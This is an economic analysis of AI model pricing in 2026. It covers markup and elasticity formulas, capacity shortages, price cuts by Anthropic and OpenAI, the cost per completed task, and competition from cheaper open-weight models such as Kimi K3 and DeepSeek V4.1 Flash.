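P is the price, and MC is marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. ε (epsilon) is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1%. Elasticity is negative because higher prices reduce sales, so the formula uses its absolute value, |ε|. The left side is the share of the price that remains after marginal cost.

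The formula comes from weighing the gain from a 1% price increase against the loss. The company gains 1% of P on each token it still sells, but loses |ε|% of its sales, each of which would have earned P − MC. At the most profitable price the gain and the loss are equal, so P = |ε| × (P − MC), which rearranges into the formula. An elasticity of −2 gives a margin of 50%, and −10 gives 10%.

Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after direct serving costs in the first half of 2026. If it sets prices to maximise its current profit and also keeps 85% of the price of an additional token, the price elasticity of demand for its tokens is only about −1.18. A 10% price rise would then reduce the number of tokens it sells by less than 12%.

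That conclusion is unreliable when capacity is short. Suppose a million output tokens sell for $20 and use $3 of chip time. If machines are idle, one more sale costs $3, so the margin is 85%. But if every machine is busy, the company has to turn away another customer to make the sale. If that customer would have paid $12, the true cost of the sale is $12. The accounts still show a margin of 85%, but the true margin is 40%, which corresponds to an elasticity of −2.5.

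Anthropic can't quickly fix a shortage of computing capacity. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), the long-term capacity it arranges takes 12 to 18 months to become available. Until then, it has to meet any extra need with costly short-term contracts.

### When a price cut pays

Let m be a company's margin and d the fraction by which it cuts its price. The profit on each token falls from m to m − d, as a share of the old price. To earn the same total profit, the company has to sell m/(m − d) times as many tokens, so

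growth needed = d / (m − d)

A company that sells 100 units at $1 each, with costs of 50 cents per unit, earns a profit of $50. If it cuts the price by 20%, it earns 30 cents per unit and has to sell 167 units, or 67% more, to earn the same profit.

| Price cut | Growth needed at a 50% margin | Growth needed at an 85% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 13% |
| 20% | 67% | 31% |
| 40% | 400% | 89% |
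| 80% | No growth is enough | 1,600% |

The margin in the formula should reflect the true cost of one more sale, so a company whose machines are already running at capacity needs more growth than its accounts suggest. It may also be unable to serve the extra tokens.

When production gets cheaper, a company can keep its price the same and take the saving as profit, so lower costs alone don't justify a price cut. But they do raise m, which reduces the growth that a price cut has to produce.

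### Prices of the newest models

Whether AI has become cheaper depends on whether the measure is the price per token of the newest model, the price of a fixed level of capability, or the cost of a finished task.

The price of new models hardly changed in 2025. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked several hundred models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection. Weighted by use, the prices of closed models changed in only 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. New versions usually launched at the old version's price, as Claude 4 Sonnet did after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

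The top prices for AI models rose in 2026. OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4, then doubled both prices for GPT-5.5. By September, GPT-6 Astra cost $10 for input and $50 for output. *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), found that flagship models got cheaper and then more expensive over three years. According to Tunguz, Google's flagship output price rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in July at $50 for output, twice the price of Opus 5.

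The top prices have since fallen by 20%. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 and $50, and their successors both cost $8 and $40. These matching prices suggest that each company's price limits the other's, even if both are far above the cost of serving the models.

Anthropic also cancelled a price rise on its mid-range model, Sonnet 5. It had planned to raise prices to $3 and $15 on 1 September, but then announced on its price page that the increase "will not occur", as *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports. Sonnet 5 stayed at $2 and $10, the same prices OpenAI now charges for GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic would have had less reason to cancel the increase if customers had lacked good alternatives.

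Even so, Sonnet's price has fallen only modestly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens in early 2025, and Sonnet 5.5 costs $2. But newer Claude models use more tokens for the same text, so input that once cost $3 to process now costs about $2.60, a fall of 13% in almost two years.

### The price of a fixed level of capability

Anthropic could keep Sonnet's price nearly steady only by repeatedly replacing the model with a better one, because the price of matching an old model has fallen quickly. Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching particular older models' scores on six benchmarks and found that it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year.

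Epoch AI was unsure the fastest price declines would continue, because its data run only from April 2023 to March 2025 and those declines came in the last year. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a GPT-4-class model fell about a thousandfold in two years, or about 32-fold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) states that the small GPT-5.6 Luna model matched the frontier models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task, a 17-fold fall. OpenAI chose the comparison to advertise a price cut, so it may be flattering, but the fall is well within the range that Epoch AI found.

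Prices for the cheapest models kept falling afterwards. GPT-5.6 Luna launched on 9 July at $1 for input and $6 for output. GPT-6 Luna now costs $0.10 and $0.50. If the newer model is at least as capable, the price of that capability has fallen by at least 90% in five months.

Prices may be falling partly because there are more sellers. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) finds that prices began falling faster in May 2024 and attributes the change to competition. Du also calculates the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of companies' market shares and equals 10,000 in a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is like going from about two equal-sized companies to about five. The timing doesn't prove that competition caused the faster price decline, because technology could have started improving faster at the same time.

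If a frontier company stopped improving its model, and the price of that model's capability fell as fast as OpenAI's comparison implies, tokens that sold for $20 would be worth about $1.20 a year later.

### The cost of a finished task

A customer ultimately wants finished work, and a cheap model that fails may not be cheap. PitchBook calculates the cost of a completed task like this:

cost per completed task = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that an attempt succeeds

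PitchBook's typical agent task uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per attempt. At current prices that costs 48 cents on Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.2 cents on GPT-6 Luna. Even if Luna succeeded only once in ten attempts, it would cost 12 cents per success, a quarter as much as a single attempt by Opus.

The token bill alone therefore can't justify the price of Opus. By PitchBook's own formula, a model at a quarter of the price that needs three tries is 25% cheaper, although PitchBook says it "is not cheaper". PitchBook's stronger argument is that a model that misreads a task once will probably misread it again. This means the formula makes cheap models look better than they are.

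The expensive model is worth its price when failed attempts waste people's time. Suppose a developer spends three minutes, worth $5, checking each attempt. The success rates below are invented.

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Checking per attempt | Success rate | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.48 | $5 | 90% | $6.09 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.24 | $5 | 85% | $6.16 |
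| GPT-6 Luna | $0.01 | $5 | 60% | $8.35 |

Anthropic's pricing power depends on how far its model leads the nearest rival. If Luna were the only alternative to Opus, Anthropic could charge about $2.52 per attempt, five times its current price, before the customer would save money by switching. But Sol is nearly as good as Opus in this example, so Anthropic could raise its price by only about 14%.

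Cost per task doesn't follow the list price exactly. When OpenAI doubled its prices with GPT-5.5, OpenRouter found that costs rose by 49% to 92% for customers who switched from GPT-5.4, according to *GPT-5.5 API Costs Doubled, But Real Bills Are Up 49-92%*. The new model gave shorter answers. But these customers chose to switch, and those facing the steepest increases may have stayed with GPT-5.4.

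The seller also earns less per task when a model needs fewer tokens. At an 85% margin, Anthropic has to sell 31% more tokens to earn the same profit after the 20% price cut on Opus 5.5. Because each task also uses about a quarter fewer tokens, customers have to delegate 74% more tasks to make up the difference. This assumes a token costs as much to produce on Opus 5.5 as on Opus 5.

The cost of completing a task of fixed difficulty has fallen roughly in line with token prices. In an Epoch AI analysis quoted by the blog Simian Words, the two differed most when the price per token fell 400-fold per year and the cost of running the whole test fell 200-fold. But firms also use new models for harder jobs, which Epoch AI notes often require more steps. A firm's average cost per task can therefore rise even as each particular task gets cheaper.

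### How buyers respond to price

Elasticity is hard to measure because better models both cost more and sell more. A simple comparison of prices and sales could therefore make customers seem less sensitive to price than they are.

Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the prices of companies that host the same open-weight model, where a price difference can't reflect a better model. They used 32,539 daily observations from OpenRouter and accounted for each host's speed, its delay before answering and the maximum length of text it accepts.

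Across hosts, regardless of which model they sold, a 1% higher price was associated with 0.55% fewer tokens. Among hosts of the same model, it was associated with 1.08% fewer. Adjusting for lasting differences between hosts as well changed the estimate to 1.11%, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points.

An elasticity of −1.11 is surprisingly small for companies selling the same product. Under the markup formula, a host facing that elasticity should charge about ten times its marginal cost, which is hard to believe when more than 20 hosts compete to serve some of these models. The estimate probably captures only reactions that happen within days. It also includes some reactions that no customer chose, because OpenRouter's software can automatically send requests to cheaper hosts.

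The figure also can't be applied directly to Claude or ChatGPT, whose prices the study didn't test in this way. The researchers infer from it that total demand for AI responds less to price than one host's sales do, because a host that lowers its price takes business from other hosts. A general fall in prices would therefore probably reduce total spending in the short run, though firms may respond much more over several years.

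*Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by the commentator whoisnnamdi, also found a price elasticity of almost exactly one, but price accounted for only 18% of the variation in a given model's use.

### The GPT-5.6 price cuts

OpenAI's price cuts in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. On 27 July it began selling two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, at half price on OpenRouter. On 30 July it also cut Terra's list price by 20% and Luna's by 80%. From then until 14 August, OpenRouter customers paid 60% less for Terra and 90% less for Luna than the original list prices, while the strongest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, stayed at its list price.

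The changes in use come from OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. The last two columns are calculated from them. The elasticity calculation uses logarithms because the changes are large.

| Model | Price | Daily tokens | Spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | −60% | 5.6 times as many | 2.2 times as much | −1.9 |
| Luna | −90% | 13.8 times as many | 1.4 times as much | −1.1 |
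| Sol | Unchanged | 1.1 times as many | 1.1 times as much | n/a |

If OpenAI's margin on Terra had been 85% before the price cut, it would have broken even on the cut once sales reached 3.4 times their old level, and sales rose well beyond that. If Luna had had the same margin, its new price would have been below cost, so no increase in sales could have made up for the cut.

These elasticities are probably too high. Terra, Luna and Sol had all launched on 9 July, and use of a successful new model grows for weeks even if its price doesn't change. Sol's use grew by only 11%, which suggests that the launch doesn't fully explain Terra and Luna's growth, but a cheap model may spread differently from an expensive one. About a quarter of the market share that Terra and Luna gained also came from OpenAI's other models.

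When the discount ended, the prices of Terra and Luna doubled, but customers used 38% more of the models' tokens per day over the next six days than during the discount. Only about a third of the customers who had tried the models kept using them, so a small number of heavy users must have produced the increase. The discount seems to have worked as a trial that persuaded some developers to build the models into their software, a response that a single elasticity describes poorly.

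OpenAI attributed the list-price cuts to efficiency. It reported that Sol had helped reduce serving costs by 20% and had raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15%. If those gains are separate, together they lower costs by about 30%, far less than Luna's 80% price cut. If Luna's costs also fell by 30%, its original margin must have been at least 71% for the new price to cover its costs.

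Competition probably explains much of the rest. In June, OpenAI was already considering steep price cuts to win customers from Anthropic and expected Anthropic to do the same, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Asianet Newsable. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that price cuts often come months after a launch, while these came after three weeks, and mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

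### Anthropic's $600 million

Anthropic estimates that it lost $600 million to lower prices between the second and third quarters, including both contractual discounts and new-model prices, according to EconoTimes. That implies the average price fell by roughly 3.4%. Revenue still rose 47%, and sales measured at the old prices grew 52%. The price cuts can't plausibly explain all of that growth, because demand would need an elasticity of −15.

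The cuts could still have been profitable. At an 85% margin, a 3.4% price cut needs about 4% more sales to break even, so the cuts had to cause about 6 of the 52 percentage points of growth. If scarce capacity lowered the true margin to 40%, they had to cause about 13 points. The cuts could have caused either amount, and Anthropic's figures aren't enough to tell which.

### Which models replace which

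Customers don't seem to treat AI models as interchangeable. If they did, every good launch would take business from all the other models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examined the use of 249 models on OpenRouter between January and April 2025. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped at once, but use of rival models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew rapidly without an obvious loss to any comparable model.

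Claude 3.7 Sonnet also kept more users than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini cost less ($1.25 per million input tokens, against $3) and scored higher on a coding test (72.9%, against 60.4% for Claude without its reasoning mode). Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had strengths that benchmarks didn't measure, or that its brand or its fit with coding tools kept people loyal. Any of these would let a company charge more than its rivals without having the best scores.

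The loyalty didn't last. Demirer and colleagues, who extended Fradkin's work to the end of 2025, found that Anthropic's share of tokens on OpenRouter peaked at 50% early in 2025 before Google overtook it. In late August, xAI's fast and cheap Grok Code Fast 1 took users from both and replaced Claude as programmers' most-used model. None of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February. Fradkin's comparisons covered only a few weeks around each launch, which may be too short a period to detect customers leaving.

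OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, and many of its customers are start-ups. The study's data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which probably serves more established firms, show less switching. By mid-2025, about half of firms used more than one model in a given month, up from a quarter two years earlier, but most of those firms still sent over 90% of their work to a single model.

The value of a better model depends heavily on the job. In late 2025, OpenRouter customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search engine rankings and $0.17 for translation. At least 90% of tokens were handled by models well below the frontier in intelligence. Frontier companies can therefore charge the highest prices in only a small part of the market by volume, though a larger part by revenue.

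### Better models, scarce capacity or costly switching

High prices could reflect better models, scarce capacity or the trouble of changing supplier. Each would have different effects once capacity becomes plentiful.

If quality supports prices, the company with the best model could charge a premium for it even as prices for older models keep falling sharply. The evidence for this is strong. Customers move to new models quickly, and on difficult work a higher success rate can be worth far more than the difference in token prices. But the premium lasts only as long as the lead, and PitchBook puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to 12 months. Keeping the lead requires constant spending on training.

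If scarcity supports prices, even the best models would become much cheaper once the shortage eased. With serving costs at 15% of revenue, a 70% price cut would reduce the margin from 85% to 50%. Plenty of evidence points to a shortage. Tunguz quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying cloud GPUs were sold out, and Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in a single quarter.

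OpenAI's pricing by speed is also consistent with a shortage of capacity. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), OpenAI halves the price for batch jobs and takes 30% off for customers who can wait up to two hours and 40% off for those who can wait up to eight. Fast service costs double the standard price, and the fastest costs triple, rising to six times the standard price in March 2027. From then on, a million output tokens will cost from $20 to $240, depending on speed. Part of the difference arises because fast answers leave less room for batching and so cost more to provide. If scarcity explains the rest, the surcharges should shrink as capacity grows.

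Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, though, because companies cut prices during the shortage, when sellers would normally raise them. Anthropic, for example, cut the price of Opus and cancelled the increase for Sonnet in the same quarter that it was renting expensive extra capacity. More efficient models may have let it serve more work with the same chips, but it could have kept the saving, so fear of losing customers to OpenAI is a better explanation for its pricing.

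If switching costs support prices, existing customers would keep paying high prices for some time after capacity became plentiful, while AI companies offered discounts to attract new customers. PitchBook argues that a rival model can't easily replace Claude Code because firms have built it deeply into their compliance rules and their systems for testing and releasing software. *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a November 2025 survey of 495 American businesses that put Anthropic's share of spending on AI coding at 54%, but Menlo Ventures, the venture firm that ran the survey, is an Anthropic investor.

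The developers who stayed with Terra and Luna after the discount ended fit this explanation, as do the Azure customers who rely on one model. But most people who tried the discounted models didn't stay, and programmers on OpenRouter left Claude for Grok within weeks. Switching costs probably give a company time to respond to a better or cheaper rival, perhaps several months when the customer is a large firm that has to retest its software. They are unlikely to let the company keep its prices high for years if its models fall behind.

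## Competition from cheaper open-weight models

Open-weight models can now do much of the work that businesses buy from Anthropic and OpenAI, in some cases for a tenth of the cost. They process most of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, but probably account for only about a quarter or less of the money spent there. The best closed models still do far better on long and difficult jobs.

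### How hosts compete on price

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model and sell access to it. These hosts don't have to recover the cost of training it. They all sell the same product, so a host that charges much more than its computing costs risks losing customers to a cheaper one. Closed models face no competition of this kind. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that in 2025, 16 hosts on OpenRouter sold DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5.

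DeepSeek released a newer model, V4.1 Flash, in September 2026, and 25 hosts now sell it. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists standard prices from 5 to 45 cents per million input tokens and from 42 cents to $1.80 per million output tokens.

Customers pay much less than the listed input prices because agents repeatedly resend the same text and hosts charge very little for stored input. Weighted by use, customers pay an average of 2.4 cents for input and 76 cents for output. The host with the lowest listed input price, 5.1 cents, collects 2.2 cents on average. Another host lists 13 cents but collects 0.7 cents, because it charges almost nothing for stored input and its customers reuse 96% of their text.

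Claude Opus 5.5 costs more than 25 times as much. A customer who reused 90% of its input would pay Anthropic about 68 cents per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

Hosts still charge different prices for the same model despite competition. About a quarter of V4.1 Flash's tokens go through hosts that charge $1.15 or more for output, over twice the lowest price. Some of these hosts' customers are paying for speed, since one host charges $1.50 and generates 260 tokens a second. But another charges $1.20 and generates only 38.

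### Licences that restrict hosts

Hosts have less freedom to compete over the largest open-weight models. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, published on Hugging Face, requires companies that sell access to language models to get a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if they have had revenue above $20 million in any 12 months. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. A firm that runs K3 only for its own staff doesn't need an agreement.

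Early evidence suggests that prices for K3 fell more slowly as a result. When Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, seven hosts offered the model on OpenRouter, and most matched Moonshot's prices of $3 for input and $15 for output, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). OpenRouter's *Kimi K3* page has since listed hosts that charge $9.60 and $10.61 for output, about a third less.

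Moonshot also wants 30% of what American cloud providers earn from K3, as The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* reports. If a host needed $7 per million output tokens to cover its own costs, this royalty would raise its break-even price to $10.

Amazon set the same $20 million threshold for Ergo, the open-weight coding model it released on 1 December, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Other large cloud providers therefore need Amazon's permission to undercut its price for Ergo.

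Developers have good reason to want such restrictions. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must be counting on later gains. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) points out that Amazon can give a model away and still make money by running it for customers. Moonshot has no cloud business of that size, and its annual recurring revenue was just over $200 million in May, according to Fortune (2026).

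The pressure on closed models' prices depends on companies like Moonshot continuing to pay for training. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi writes that Chinese industrial policy probably helps support these companies, though he concedes that outsiders cannot measure how much. State support could let them keep releasing open models even if the models never made a profit.

### Prices and test scores in December 2026

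The table compares open and closed models on four sets of tasks, with scores rounded to whole percentages. Amazon (2026) published the scores when it released Ergo. The first two sets are private and come from Amazon's businesses, which range from retail to chip design. The other two are public. DeepSWE tests coding, and Terminal-Bench Science tests scientific computing.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input and output | Amazon's coding tasks | Amazon's longest tasks | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench Science |
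|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | $8, $40 | 79% | 73% | 75% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | $4, $20 | 85% | 60% | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed, older) | $5, $30 | 55% | 7% | 69% | 6% |
| Ergo (open) | $1, $3 | 65% | 21% | 74% | 21% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | $2, $10 | 59% | 13% | 78% | 36% |
| Mistral Large 4 (open) | n/a | 39% | 8% | 59% | 3% |

Open-weight models have caught up with closed models on ordinary coding but remain far behind on long or scientific tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro beats every closed model in the table on DeepSWE, but it trails Opus 5.5 by 27 percentage points on Amazon's coding tasks, and on the longest tasks it completes 13% against 60% for Opus. The difficulty of the work probably explains more of this difference than training on public test questions, which may also have inflated some scores. Terminal-Bench Science is also public and shows a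 similarly large gap.

Ergo's 65% may overstate its ability. Amazon built the model and wrote the private tests, though it kept their tasks out of Ergo's training data. Ergo beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three of those tests but loses to it on eight of the nine public ones.

Amazon didn't include DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 27% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another test of coding agents. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro scored 67% on the same test. The cheapest open models are therefore much weaker than the best ones, which aren't especially cheap. K3.1 Pro has the same list price as two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol.

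Comparing models by cost per task gives different results from comparing them by price per token. On Amazon's coding tasks, Ergo cost an average of $1.41 and K3.1 Pro $1.58, although K3.1 Pro's price per token is two to three times as high. Ergo cost a tenth as much as Opus 5.5, so Opus must have cost about $14, nine times as much as K3.1 Pro at only twice the list price. Stored input costs the same 20 cents for both K3.1 Pro and Opus, so Opus must have used at least three times as many tokens. Opus also took about 50 minutes per task, compared with 22 for K3.1 Pro and 14 for Ergo. Part of its lead probably comes from doing more work before it stops.

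### How long open models take to catch up

Nagle and Yue measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the best closed model in each week and counting the weeks until an open model matched its score. On a test of PhD-level science questions, the average lag was 27 weeks in the first half of 2024, 17 weeks in the second half and 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. The lag shrinks as open models approach the leading score, then jumps when someone releases a better closed model.

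On broad tests, open models followed even more closely in 2026. Outlook Business reports that in July, Artificial Analysis rated Kimi K3 about level with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 that same month. K3 scored 44 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. In October, K3.1 Pro scored 55, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Opus 5.5 at 58, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra by September, so open models trailed OpenAI by a month or two on this index.

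Results on Amazon's private tasks suggest a longer lag for open models. GPT-6 Astra completed 81% of the coding tasks, and no open model had come close to that by December. Ergo had only passed GPT-5.5.

The difference is greatest on the longest tasks, where GPT-5.5 completed 7% and Fable 5.2 completed 73%. Open models have overtaken the older closed models on these tasks, but the newest closed models have improved much faster. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that public tests miss many of the frontier models' most impressive improvements. If so, a buyer who relies on a broad index will think open models are closer to the frontier than they are.

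### Share of tokens and share of spending

Between May and September 2025, open models processed 20.7% of the tokens on OpenRouter but earned only 4.2% of the revenue. The difference follows almost entirely from price:

open models' share of spending = s × r ÷ (s × r + 1 − s)

Nagle and Yue found that open models cost about 15.7% as much as closed models, weighted by use. At that price, open models' 20.7% share of tokens would account for about 3.9% of spending on open and closed models combined, close to the actual figure.

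In one week of September 2025, the leading closed-model companies took in $4.2 million through OpenRouter, while models from the leading open-model developers brought in $142,000. Anthropic earned $2.7 million of the closed-model total. DeepSeek's models brought in the most among the open models, at $76,000.

The token shares have since reversed. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz found that open-weight models processed 69.1% of the tokens in a later snapshot and closed models 30.9%. At the earlier price ratio, open models would receive about 26% of the spending. If they cost a twenty-fifth as much as closed models, roughly the price ratio of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to Opus 5.5, they would receive 8%.

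Closed models may have gained business even as their share of tokens on OpenRouter fell from 79% to 31%. If total tokens on the platform grew more than 2.6-fold between the two measurements, customers used closed models more than before. Cheap models can add a lot of work that nobody would have paid Anthropic to do, such as sorting millions of old customer emails.

OpenRouter also accounts for slightly less than 1% of the market that Nagle and Yue studied. Because it makes switching easy, its customers probably use open models more than most firms do. But its data leave out firms that run open models on their own machines.

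Nagle and Yue estimated how much buyers could save by replacing closed models with open ones that were both cheaper and higher-scoring. The average price would fall by more than 70%, which they extrapolate to $24.8 billion in savings across the whole market in 2025. That total depends on Menlo Ventures' $35.1 billion estimate of the market's size, and Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. Under two other estimates of the market's size, the savings could be as high as $48.3 billion.

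The true savings are probably smaller, because test scores don't measure everything buyers get. K3.1 Pro scores higher than Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE at half the list price, but on Amazon's private coding tasks, Opus succeeds 85% of the time and K3.1 Pro 59%. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they can't observe everything buyers care about, so some choices that look wasteful in their data may have been sensible.

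### When a cheaper model saves money

Suppose a task costs $1 on Opus 5.5 and 10 cents on Ergo, with the success rates from Amazon's test rounded to 85% and 65%. Let F be what a failure costs the firm, such as the time a developer spends finding the error and finishing the job by hand. The expected cost of a task is then:

Opus: $1 + 0.15F

Ergo: $0.10 + 0.35F

Opus costs 90 cents more to run but fails 20 percentage points less often, so it is cheaper overall only when a failure costs more than $4.50 ($0.90 ÷ 0.20). At the actual costs in Amazon's test, about $14.10 for Opus and $1.41 for the other model, a failure would have to cost more than $63, which is about 38 minutes of work for a developer who costs $100 an hour.

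The firm can do better by using both models. Model routing means sending each task to whichever of several models suits it. If software can recognise failures automatically, the firm can try Ergo on every task and send only its failures to Opus:

$0.10 + 0.35 × $1 = $0.45

This costs less than half as much as using Opus for everything, and it should succeed at least as often. The combined success rate is 85% if Opus can solve every task that Ergo solves, and about 95% if the two models' failures are unrelated. The average task would take about 32 minutes instead of 50.

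The calculation assumes that both models do as well on the firm's tasks as on Amazon's, that a failed attempt leaves no damage to repair, and that detecting failures is free and reliable. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. If automatic tests missed a fifth of the failures, at least seven in every 100 tasks would fail unnoticed, compared with three if the firm used only Opus.

Human checking can cancel the saving, because each task that Ergo fails needs a second check. At the costs in Amazon's test, trying Ergo first saves money only if a check costs less than about $22, or 13 minutes of the developer's time. Routing therefore suits jobs with good automatic tests, especially coding. A law firm that needs a partner to read every draft would spend less by starting with the better model.

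### Firms that have moved work

Some firms choose a model before starting a task, based on how difficult the task is. Andy Fang, chief technology officer of the American delivery company DoorDash, wrote in a July post quoted by Fortune that the company sends "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model. His wording suggests that DoorDash kept its harder tasks on other models.

Cursor built its Composer 2.5 coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Sacra points out that open weights give a coding company more control over its costs and the model's behaviour, while it keeps its relationship with its users. Cursor has an extra reason to want that control, because Anthropic both supplies models to coding companies and competes with them through Claude Code.

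A company like this can save a lot. The coding app in the earlier example charges a hobbyist $20 a month and pays Anthropic $12 of it. If the app's maker moved three quarters of the work to its own model at a tenth of the cost, its model bill would fall to $3.90, and it would keep $16.10 instead of $8. Anthropic would lose $9 of its $12. The hobbyist would still pay $20 and might not notice the change.

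Open models also help other developers train new ones. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its own model, Inkling.

### What keeps other firms away

In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle says that moving a system built around a closed model to an open one can cost more than it saves at first. He also considers concerns about reliability, regulation and security legitimate. But he rejects the fear that using an open model makes a firm's data public, since the firm can run the model on its own servers.

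Few firms can run the largest models on their own hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights alone take up 1.56 terabytes. Most businesses would have to use a host, which again raises the question of who can see their data. According to Sacra, Fireworks hosts K3 only on computers in the United States and keeps no customer data. This should satisfy many security departments that would refuse to send data to Moonshot.

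But using an American host doesn't remove the political risk. The Next Web reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested adding Moonshot to trade blacklists. American officials have accused the company of acquiring chips illegally and of copying other companies' models, which Moonshot denies. If the government banned the sale of access to K3, a firm that had built the model into its product might have to replace it at short notice.

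Matt Wood, chief AI and technology officer of Amazon's cloud division, told Fried that customers lacked a capable open model from a trusted American company. Nvidia, Meta, Arcee AI and Reflection also offer American open-weight models. On Amazon's private coding tasks, Ergo scored 65%, compared with 59% for the Chinese model K3.1 Pro and 51% for Inkling 2 Small, the best American open model before Ergo. On these results, a firm that avoids Chinese models no longer has to accept a weaker model for coding. It still has to for scientific computing, where K3.1 Pro scores 36% and Ergo 21%.

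### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on a stronger model's answers, can be cheap compared with discovering how to build the stronger model. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $100,000 in output tokens at Opus 5.5's price. Artzi argues that if the accusations of distillation are true, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp."

Fried reports that some outside experts suspect distillers supplied much of the 5% to 7% of revenue that Anthropic attributes to customers who broke its rules. The smallest amount consistent with that estimate, $1.7 billion, is 17,000 times the price of the million answers described above. Either developers are distilling Claude on an enormous scale, or much of the money comes from other breaches.

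Sales to distillers may also cost Anthropic more than they bring in, because they help create a cheaper competitor. Suppose that all the revenue from breaches came from distillation, that it earned Anthropic's usual 85% margin after serving costs, and that lower prices would bring no extra sales. Anthropic would then gain by refusing these customers if that let it avoid cutting everyone else's prices by about 5% or 6%.

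Distillation has become harder as models have turned into agents. A chatbot's answer contains most of what another model needs to imitate it, but a coding agent's skill lies in how it responds when a test fails. Developers teach this skill through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in simulated work environments and is scored on the results. Interconnects argues that these environments and their prompts now matter most, and that companies can hide them much more easily than a model's answers.

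Moonshot AI appears able to make large improvements through its own training. K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 13% for K3 three months earlier. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the improvement to much more computing for the later stage of training, with reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. This account doesn't rule out distillation, but it suggests that enforcing Anthropic's terms would slow the open-weight developers without stopping them.

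### Lost sales or harder work

Interconnects expects OpenAI and Anthropic to remain part of a small group of very valuable companies, like today's cloud providers. It predicts that open models will create more value in total, but many companies will share it. On this view, cheap models mainly take routine work and leave the leaders with the most difficult and profitable jobs.

The opposing view is that routine work makes up much of what the leading companies now sell, and the routing example supports it. Opus still receives every task that Ergo can't do, but Anthropic earns an average of 35 cents, instead of $1, for each task the firm delegates. The firm's average cost per task falls by 55%, and it would have to respond by delegating almost three times as many tasks for Anthropic's revenue to recover.

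At the cheap end of the market, closed models have largely lost their price premium. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna in July, one day before DeepSeek released an improved version of its V4 Flash model. OpenAI may have been responding to DeepSeek's earlier preview, or the timing may be a coincidence. Of the 25 companies that host DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, only one has a lower standard input price than GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's current small model, and two have a lower output price.

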